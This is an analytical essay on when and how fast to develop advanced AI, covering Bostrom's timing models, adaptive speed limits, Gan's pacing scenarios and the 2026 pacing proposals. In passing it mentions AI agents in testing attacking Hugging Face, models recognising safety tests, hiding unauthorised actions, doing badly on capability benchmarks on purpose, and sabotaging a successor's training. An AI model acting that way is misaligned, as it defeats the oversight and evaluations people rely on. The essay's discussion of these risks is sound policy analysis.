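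In the two-period example, reversible adoption is worth 10 only if people are certain to withdraw a harmful technology. If they withdraw it with probability s, adoption is worth 4 + 6s. Waiting to learn the truth is worth 8, so adoption is better only if s is above two thirds. A firm promise to stop can therefore make it reasonable to adopt a technology sooner, and abandoning that promise weakens the case for going ahead.

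A government or company can tell from its incidents whether it is losing the ability to correct mistakes. The main warning signs are that mistakes take longer to discover, victims find them before the developer does, and similar failures occur soon after work resumes. The arrangements for correcting mistakes are working if work can be stopped quickly and the same failures don't return. They are probably too expensive if years of costly pauses and spare capacity reveal no serious mistakes and prevent no identifiable harm.

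## Deciding how long to wait

Pausing before a dangerous step gives people time to find mistakes and make the step safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime. Whoever decides when to proceed must therefore weigh the risk that more preparation would remove against the chance that something else kills them while they wait.

### A rule for a single step

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a minimal model of this choice by Binder (2021). In this model, people survive only if they last until the step and the step then succeeds. Success ends every other danger, and failure is fatal. If the background hazard rate is h, and the step would succeed with probability s(t) after t years of preparation, then

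chance of survival = e^(−h·t) × s(t).

The first factor shrinks as people wait and the second grows. Their product is largest when

s′(t) / s(t) = h,

where s′(t) is the yearly gain in s. So people should wait as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away.

Suppose, for illustration, that the step has a 20 percent risk of failure today, that this risk falls by a fifth each year, and that the background hazard is 1 percent a year. Waiting one year raises the step's chance of success from 80 to 84 percent, a proportional gain of 5 percent, for a 1 percent loss to the background hazard. After six years the step's risk is 5.2 percent, and another year would bring a proportional gain of 1.1 percent. After seven years the risk is 4.2 percent, and another year would bring a gain of 0.9 percent, which is less than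 the loss. The best wait is therefore about seven years.

If the step's risk falls by only 2 percent a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success by just 0.5 percent, half of what the background hazard takes away. People should then go at once. The chances of survival in the two cases are:

| Wait | Step risk falls 20 percent a year | Step risk falls 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
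| None | 80% | 80% |
| 3 years | 87% | 79% |
| 7 years | 89% | 77% |
| 15 years | 85% | 73% |
| 30 years | 74% | 66% |

Missing the best date by a few years does little harm in either case. Misjudging how fast preparation makes the step safer does more. People who go at once because they wrongly expect slow progress lose about nine percentage points, and people who wait seven years because they wrongly expect fast progress lose about three.

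If the step's risk, p, falls at a steady continuous rate r, people should go when

p = h / (r + h).

If the risk falls by 20 percent a year, r = 0.223, so in the first case they should take the step when the risk reaches about 4.3 percent. When several parties can take the step, the most impatient one determines when it happens. A ruler who has a 2.5 percent chance each year of losing power, and cares about nothing else, would take it after about three years, when it still carries a 10 percent risk for everyone.

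People can apply the rule once a year by asking whether the past year's work reduced the risk of taking the step by more than the background hazard. They have probably waited too long if several years of work have barely reduced that risk, and they went too early if it was still falling quickly when they took the step.

But looking only one year ahead can mislead them. Suppose safety research achieves nothing for two years while people build a testing facility, then halves the step's risk in the third. In each of the first two years, the rule favors going at once, with an 80 percent chance of survival, though waiting all three years would give them 87 percent. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's model of growth and extinction risk by letting people pause for safety work, had a similar error. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the original code had found only locally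 best pauses, and that the corrected code showed pausing was worthwhile in cases where the original had missed this.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but has only months to live without surgery. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

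His paper considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also includes the interests of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

He begins by comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

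(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk. The calculation leaves out the option of launching later, and it treats a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years as better than a certain 40. It also depends on a very large extension of life. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Before the launch they die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 0.07 percent. His formula implies that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

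(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Because m₁ is so small, this is almost exactly the rule from Binder's model, with each person's own chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction. People who think only of their own lives face a higher background hazard, so they should be willing to make the transition earlier and accept more risk.

### How fast safety improves, and how much the future counts

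These are Bostrom's best waiting times when a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone:

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3 percent discounting | 3 percent discounting, and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | never launch | launch at once |
| 0.1 percent | launch at once | 142 years | launch at once |
| 1 percent | launch at once | 29 years | launch at once |
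| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Without discounting, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. A short wait removes most of the risk if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, people would die of other causes before the launch became much safer. Waits of decades make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real. For example, with a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

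Discounting means giving less weight to later years. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about as much as 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never drops from 97 to 44 percent, which is why, with discounting, nobody should launch at a 50 percent risk that never falls. If life after a launch would be twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 72 percent. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting makes an earlier launch better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

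Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He does this by treating extra years as worth less to someone who already expects many. Adding a moderate degree of this caution to the assumptions in the last column lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. After that wait, the launch still has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

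The constant death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The 170,000 daily deaths among some 8.3 billion people amount to about 0.75 percent a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. At that rate, and without discounting, the best wait for a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year would be about 20 years rather than nine. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is between nine and about 20 years.

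Waiting would also do less harm if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is treatments that reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose no more lives than they would in ten years at today's death rates. The best wait would be shorter if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people produce biological weapons.

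### Going fast, then pausing

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the system itself under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress just after the system is built and before it enters general use.

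In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people need five years to reach the capability, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months and at 25 percent a year for another year, before progress slows again. Those 1.3 years of rapid progress reduce the risk by 48 percent, compared with 23 percent for the five years before. The best pause after reaching the capability is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50 percent, and about nine months if it is 20 percent. If people could also shorten the first five years, the best policy in the model would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means skipping those years entirely and then pausing for 1.3 years.

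This advice is risky if the pause might not happen. With a starting risk of 20 percent, people who skip the five years and then pause would launch at a risk of about 10.5 percent. If competition forced them to skip the pause as well, they would launch at the full 20 percent. If they had taken the five years but not paused, the risk would have been about 15.5 percent. Anyone who wants to speed up now and pause later should explain who will enforce the pause. Bostrom himself says the leading developers are only a few months apart.

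Bostrom also assumes the burst of safety progress. He gives plausible reasons for it, but he chose the rates to illustrate the idea. And a pause before general use makes people safer only if the system cannot do great harm while researchers study it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents still in testing, so developers can't assume that testing is safe.

In a further version, Bostrom replaces the fixed launch date with a plan that depends on safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, the tests delay the launch by a year and a half on average and lower the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off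 on average in both cases, because the launch happens sooner when a system seems safe and later when it seems dangerous. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. It also helps less if dangerous systems recognise the tests.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so AI advances abruptly once it ends. A government that enforces a long pause may build a system of control that is dangerous in itself.

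A temporary pause may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A pause could become permanent even if nobody is inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reasons to wait a few more decades.

He compares three kinds of pause:

- **A leading developer uses up its lead.** This needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It can last only as long as the lead does.
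- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, but it is more likely to continue after it has stopped being useful or to push work into the military.
- **Countries agree on a ban.** This could prevent development from moving abroad, but it requires strict enforcement, and if it covered the whole world, nobody anywhere could resume the work.

Bostrom suggests that even if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

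Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, so the length of the list is little evidence of whether a pause would do more harm than good. Some of them are reasons to design a pause carefully rather than avoid one. For example, an end date makes a pause less likely to become permanent, and including military programmes removes one way around it. Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

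### Who decides, and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban.

The surgery analogy makes this objection stronger, because a surgeon can operate on one patient today and on another in ten years, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk at the same time. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and says that giving extra weight to the worst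 off would probably bring the best date forward.

In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly complained that Bostrom's calculation leaves the patient's own wishes out of the decision. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks and benefits. He added that morally imperfect processes would probably determine the outcome anyway, so it was useful to ask how various people might want to influence it. His reply is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it does not show that anyone has the right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

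Kulveit and Häggström also argue that most people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Häggström expects that the average person, if offered a life of 1,000 years, would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He doesn't cite a survey, and people do accept risks of that size in surgery, but usually only for themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one. In his paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out.

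Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the harbour slogan to support racing ahead while ignoring the paper's caveats, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Häggström considers the caveats a way to avoid responsibility, because Bostrom chose to publish the calculation that favours speed and leave the impersonal one for later.

### Whether the promised lifespan carries the result

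One commenter objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but replied that a larger figure did not have this effect in his fuller models, which discount the future and give less value to each extra year.

The commenter's claim is wrong even for the simplest timing model. If the risk of a failed launch starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, extending life after a successful launch from 1,400 years to forever would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. A longer life after success raises what people lose by dying before the launch, but it raises what they lose in a failed launch by about the same proportion. Cutting life after success to 60 years would lengthen the best wait to about 19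 years.

Whether superintelligence would greatly extend everyone's life therefore matters more than by how much. If a successful launch had only an even chance of extending life at all, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching would fall only from 97 to 94 percent without discounting, but from 44 to 28 percent with discounting at 3 percent.

Other commenters complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely people are to defeat ageing by other means. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. The commenter cousin_it argued that some outcomes may be worse than death, since people in control of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculations do not include such outcomes. Any real chance of one would be a further reason to wait,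 if people used the time to prevent it.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Another forum critic, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it is worth working out because it may form part of a more plausible view. He also thinks that real governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. A commenter cited some evidence on Bostrom's side. Schubert and colleagues found that people do not regard human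 extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way, though this doesn't show that they are indifferent to it.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom now summarises the paper as arguing that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose a good future would last ten million years and every year counts equally. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 100,000 years of that future, while waiting a century loses only 100. On this view, the chance that humanity dies out during the delay matters far more than the lost time.

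The impersonal view therefore leads back to Binder's rule, with humanity's chance of extinction as the background hazard. For a step that carries a 20 percent risk today, the best waits are roughly:

| Background hazard per year | Step risk falls 20 percent a year | Step risk falls 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (a low extinction hazard) | 17 years | 71 years |
| 1 percent (a high extinction hazard) | 7 years | go at once |
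| 2.5 percent (Bostrom's individual death rate) | 3 years | go at once |

People can also give future generations some weight without letting them decide everything. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's simplest timing model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the launch moves from 8 months to 11 years from now. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of killing everyone falls from about 19 to 6 percent. But at the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years, so the sacrifice would be very unequal.

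Counting future generations does not always favour waiting. If the extinction hazard is 1 percent a year and the step gets safer by only 2 percent a year, going at once is better whether or not we count them. Counting them makes the most difference when the extinction hazard is low and safety improves slowly but steadily. In that case, anyone who argues for a long delay should be able to show that the step is getting safer, and anyone who argues for a short one should explain why the people alive today may take the risk for everyone after them.

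## Setting a speed limit when the value of extra time is unknown

Nobody has measured how much safer each extra year of waiting makes the next step in advanced AI. Anyone who now writes a pacing rule, which deliberately limits how fast a technology's capability grows, therefore has to decide how long to wait without knowing how much the extra time will help. If safety research turns out to be weak, a modest slowdown may achieve almost nothing, while a strict limit on risk may hold development back for years.

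Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared how quickly machines were changing, though he feared none of the existing ones. He asked whether people should check that change "while we can still check it".

### A cap that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo imagine a regulator and a firm with a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. At first, neither knows which. The further the firm scales the technology up, the more society gains if it is beneficial and loses if it is harmful, and nobody can reverse an increase in scale. Both learn by doing and by waiting, and the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm takes harm less seriously than society does, or keeps more than its share of the gains.

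Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax, a permanent cap, or a cap that rises on a fixed schedule. At each date the regulator uses everything it has learned so far to set a maximum scale for the technology. The firm can choose any scale up to that maximum without paying anything. For example, a regulator might let a company double the computing power it uses for training this year, and allow another doubling next year only if no evidence of danger has appeared.

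The right cap is the speed at which the regulator would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get that way, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap never does worse, because the firm can only deviate by going slower, and since it worries less about harm than society does, it slows down only when society would want it to.

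Suppose society gains 10 from a unit of the technology if it is beneficial and loses 30 if it is harmful, but the firm bears only a third of that loss. Society wants to stop when the chance of harm exceeds 25 percent, and the firm wants to stop when it exceeds 50 percent. Whenever the firm chooses to stop, society is better off. The full proof also covers firms that go slowly to keep their options open.

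A regulator can also announce a good rule and abandon it later. If it adds a bonus for firms that scale up all the way to the cap, the guarantee stays the same, because at worst the firm follows the regulator's own path. But once the firm is partway there, the regulator would rather cancel the bonus, because without it a firm with bad news would stop earlier. A tax on scaling up has the opposite fault, because it could keep a firm below the level the regulator wanted. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain cap is the only rule that provides the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

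### What the guarantee does not cover

"Worst case" here refers to what the firm knows and wants, not to how dangerous the technology is. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and chooses the cap that is best on average given that probability. If it starts at 5 percent when the evidence supports 40 percent, it will set the cap too high, and the theorem does not protect against that error.

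The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has scaled up and to stop it at the cap. The firm must not be more cautious than society, because a company afraid of lawsuits might stop too early, and a cap can't push it forward. Holding back preserves an option only if people can't scale the technology down again later. A regulator that has no reason to change its rule may still change it if an election brings in a government with other aims.

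Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where the technology also becomes safer over time, as people develop vaccines, laws or safety methods. They assume that safety improves more slowly when the technology is already at a large scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but to set it, the regulator needs to know how fast the technology becomes safer. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

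### Two promises and one unknown number

In Gan's model, a regulator makes two promises before knowing safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard rate. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard rate in every month. The second is a deadline, which limits how much later AI may reach any level of capability than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead.

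Gan tests these promises on a scenario from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Computing power doubles every six months. In Gan's version, AI companies devote 50 percent of it to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

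The hazard rate is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from the current model and from every later one. The regulator's sums then go as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
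2. Bringing it down by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total, before rounding, is 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months on top of the original 18, so at most 30 months are available.
5. Safety productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the value Gan assumes.

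If research is only half as productive as assumed, the learning takes more than 34 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. Rearranging the work or pausing at a different time doesn't help, because companies can't produce the knowledge any faster. Even 0.57 is too optimistic, since it leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

The length of the deadline matters as much as the productivity of research. If a rival could catch up in six months instead of 12, the minimum would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. If an agreement with the rival made a two-year delay safe, the minimum would fall to 0.41, so diplomacy can partly make up for weak safety research.

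### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan also constructs a policy that can keep both promises. For the first 12 months, companies stop making models more capable and put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop models just as they would have at full speed, but exactly a year later.

Computing power has quadrupled by the second stage, so capability research that would have needed 50 percent of the original computers now needs only 12.5 percent of the larger stock. The other 87.5 percent can keep producing safety knowledge while development catches up.

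This policy works if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. It needs more than the minimum of 0.57 mainly because each new model brings step hazard as well as state hazard. In the scenario, this doubles the danger at the end, so companies have to halve the danger one more time. With productivity at 0.69 of the assumed value, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure is based on the full assumed value, so the comparison slightly understates how much the policy helps. At the full assumed value, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk.

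Over five years, the policy reduces the value customers get from AI services by 13 percent, even though they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is this small because services grow so quickly that most of their value comes in the later years. The figure also includes those later services at full value, with no discount for the chance that nobody is alive to use them.

Better evidence about productivity makes the promises cheaper to keep:

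| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 13 percent |
| 1 (the assumed value) | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 4.1 percent |

A monthly ceiling gives little protection without a limit on the total. Companies that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would accumulate a hazard of about 1.48, which implies a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. The learning policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator could avoid this problem by limiting the cumulative hazard directly.

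### Where the numbers come from

All of these results rest on one group's judgments, and nobody has measured any of the risks. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment is, and gives its figures only as an example.

Gan works out the assumed productivity of safety research from the project's guess that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and finds that, to achieve the cut, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. If the project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the calculation would have given less than half that productivity, and no rule could have met both promises under the same ceiling.

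The minimum of 0.57 does not depend on the assumed 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan gets the same minimum with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, because the ceiling falls in proportion. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If the danger continues beyond that point, the totals are too low.

Another assumption is that what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, the policy of learning first requires higher productivity than assumed.

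Companies could start testing the productivity of safety research now by recording how often models of similar capability take serious unauthorised actions, using the same tests each time. At the usual share of computing power, Gan's assumed productivity implies that the danger from a model of given capability halves about every eight months. If the rate of unauthorised actions has not fallen by well over half after a year of safety research, productivity is probably lower than Gan assumes. A fall that large would be weaker evidence for Gan's assumption, because the models may have learned to hide what they do.

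### When a slowdown adds to the danger

A speed limit can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when models are most dangerous.

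A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing from it. The first models in the scenario are not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies afterwards pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. But a pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. The benefit could also disappear if hurried steps are more dangerous than slow ones, as they are in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when the exponent is above 1.

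Rules that fix how companies use their computers make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on monthly risk does the opposite. In the scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if productivity is as assumed, 25 months if it is half that, and 52 months if it is a quarter. A government therefore has to decide whether it would rather accept more danger than it expected or more delay.

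Gan compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The chance of catastrophe changes by these amounts:

| Rule | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 71 points lower | 15 points lower |
| Early pause, with the freed computers used for safety | 68 points lower | 21 points lower |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 74 points lower | 24 points higher |
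| Research only with older models | 36 points lower | 12 points higher |

The first two rules are the most reliable because they move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. It slows companies down only once the danger reaches the limit, late in the scenario.

Companies could also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking the computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent, and that customers would lose about two months' worth of services. The best rule tested that also reduced capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services. But taking computing power from customers works only if they are using a lot of it. At one leading company, at least 73 percent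 of spending on computing went to things other than paying customers, and on those figures the loss is smaller if the extra computing power comes from capability research.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". People could support developing these tools without agreeing on when to use them or how much to slow down.

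A week later the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for American companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computers to serve customers and none to improve their models.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies would use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
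- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The project would start with the pause, the simplest rule, then use either the second or third and work towards the fourth. According to the project, the government could already impose a pace on companies, with little preparation.

Companies could find ways around each rule. During a pause, they could stockpile training data. Under the second rule, they could sell computing time to another firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy that data. The project would therefore ban them from buying such data and from training on their customers' data.

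Safety research is also hard to tell from capability research, since many studies are both. The project would address this by making companies publish nearly everything they do with the computers reserved for safety. A company that secretly used them for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But companies may avoid testing their most advanced methods on those computers, which would make the safety research less relevant. The project suggests reserving 5 percent of computers at first and raising the share if the arrangement works.

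One advantage of the third rule is that the public would get each new model before its developer could use it for research. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage the training of its successor. Sceptics who expect AI to progress slowly would lose little by accepting the rule, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model will be almost as good as the latest.

The project considers the risk ceiling the best option if governments implement it well, because it rewards companies for making their models safer as well as for slowing down. It concedes that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling also depends on subjective estimates of risk, so companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company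 it disliked.

The project and Gan disagree about when extra time is worth most. The project wants most of the delay near the end, when AI is most dangerous and smart enough to help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, when it would cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to pause would be about nine months in. Pausing then would leave a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once, so waiting gains little even on assumptions that favour a later pause.

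In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He does not want companies to stop training models, but he argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

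This is a claim about safety productivity. Amodei's reason is that today's models are much more useful to study than earlier ones. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Koh and Sanguanmoo agree, in hindsight, that the 2023 proposal was premature. The argument makes it plausible that safety productivity has risen since then, but not that it is high enough. Amodei went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

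Christiano gave a different reason for slowing down in his lectures that month. In the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarises Christiano's view that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. Extra time could then be valuable even if safety research made little progress, if people used it to develop those capabilities. In his view, people should not rely on progress slowing by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that this will happen in the next four years.

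### What someone has to observe

Each rule works only if somebody outside the company can check the quantity it limits. The rules also fail in different ways:

| Rule | What someone must observe | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive speed limit | How far the firm has scaled up, and new evidence of harm | The cap stays the same or rises after bad news |
| Pause | That no computers train or improve models | Capability jumps as soon as the pause ends |
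| Minimum shares | What companies use their computers for, and the safety research they publish | Capability grows as fast as before, or new models are no safer |
| Older models for research | Which model does each piece of research | Progress is faster than the older models could explain |
| Monthly risk ceiling | The risk, as outside assessors judge it | Estimates stay just below the ceiling while incidents get worse |
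| Maximum delay | How close rivals are at each level of capability | A rival overtakes |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because data centres are large and inspectors can tell training from serving customers. Risk is the hardest to check but is also what people care about most, so whoever sets the limit has to choose between a rule that inspectors can enforce and one that limits risk directly.

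Any limit on capability needs a way to measure capability. The AI Futures Project suggests an index of many test scores, with some of the tests kept private. Companies might train their models to do badly on it to avoid stricter limits, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's own research records. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as an aid to pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A base model has not yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant, so this measure would miss any gains from that training.

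### The case against a speed limit

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will not. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that each week a company holds back, its competitors can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Even if every company wanted a slower pace, none would want to go first. This is a good reason not to rely on individual companies, and it supports a rule that binds all of them.

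No international authority exists to impose such a rule on countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which copy American models and could steal American methods. This may be true while China is behind, but the effect weakens as Chinese research improves. The project estimates the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. If those estimates are too high, the 12-month deadline in Gan's scenario is too long. The first sign of this would be a Chinese model that matched the best American one earlier than expected.

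Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, doubts that research will slow at all. He said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities, like OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, would not reduce dangers inside the companies.

Slower progress also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How much people lose depends on the rule. Under a pause they would keep today's models, which Rodriguez thinks they are nowhere near using fully. Minimum shares would give customers weaker models but more computing power, 70 percent instead of the 45 percent in Gan's scenario. Gan's policy of learning first would take away everything for 30 months, which hospitals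 that had come to rely on AI could hardly accept. A government that chose this policy would need to exempt such uses, leaving less computing power for safety research.

A speed limit may also protect the companies that help write it. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour itself. That accusation would be justified if the limits mainly stopped smaller companies from catching up while the leading companies kept their exemptions.

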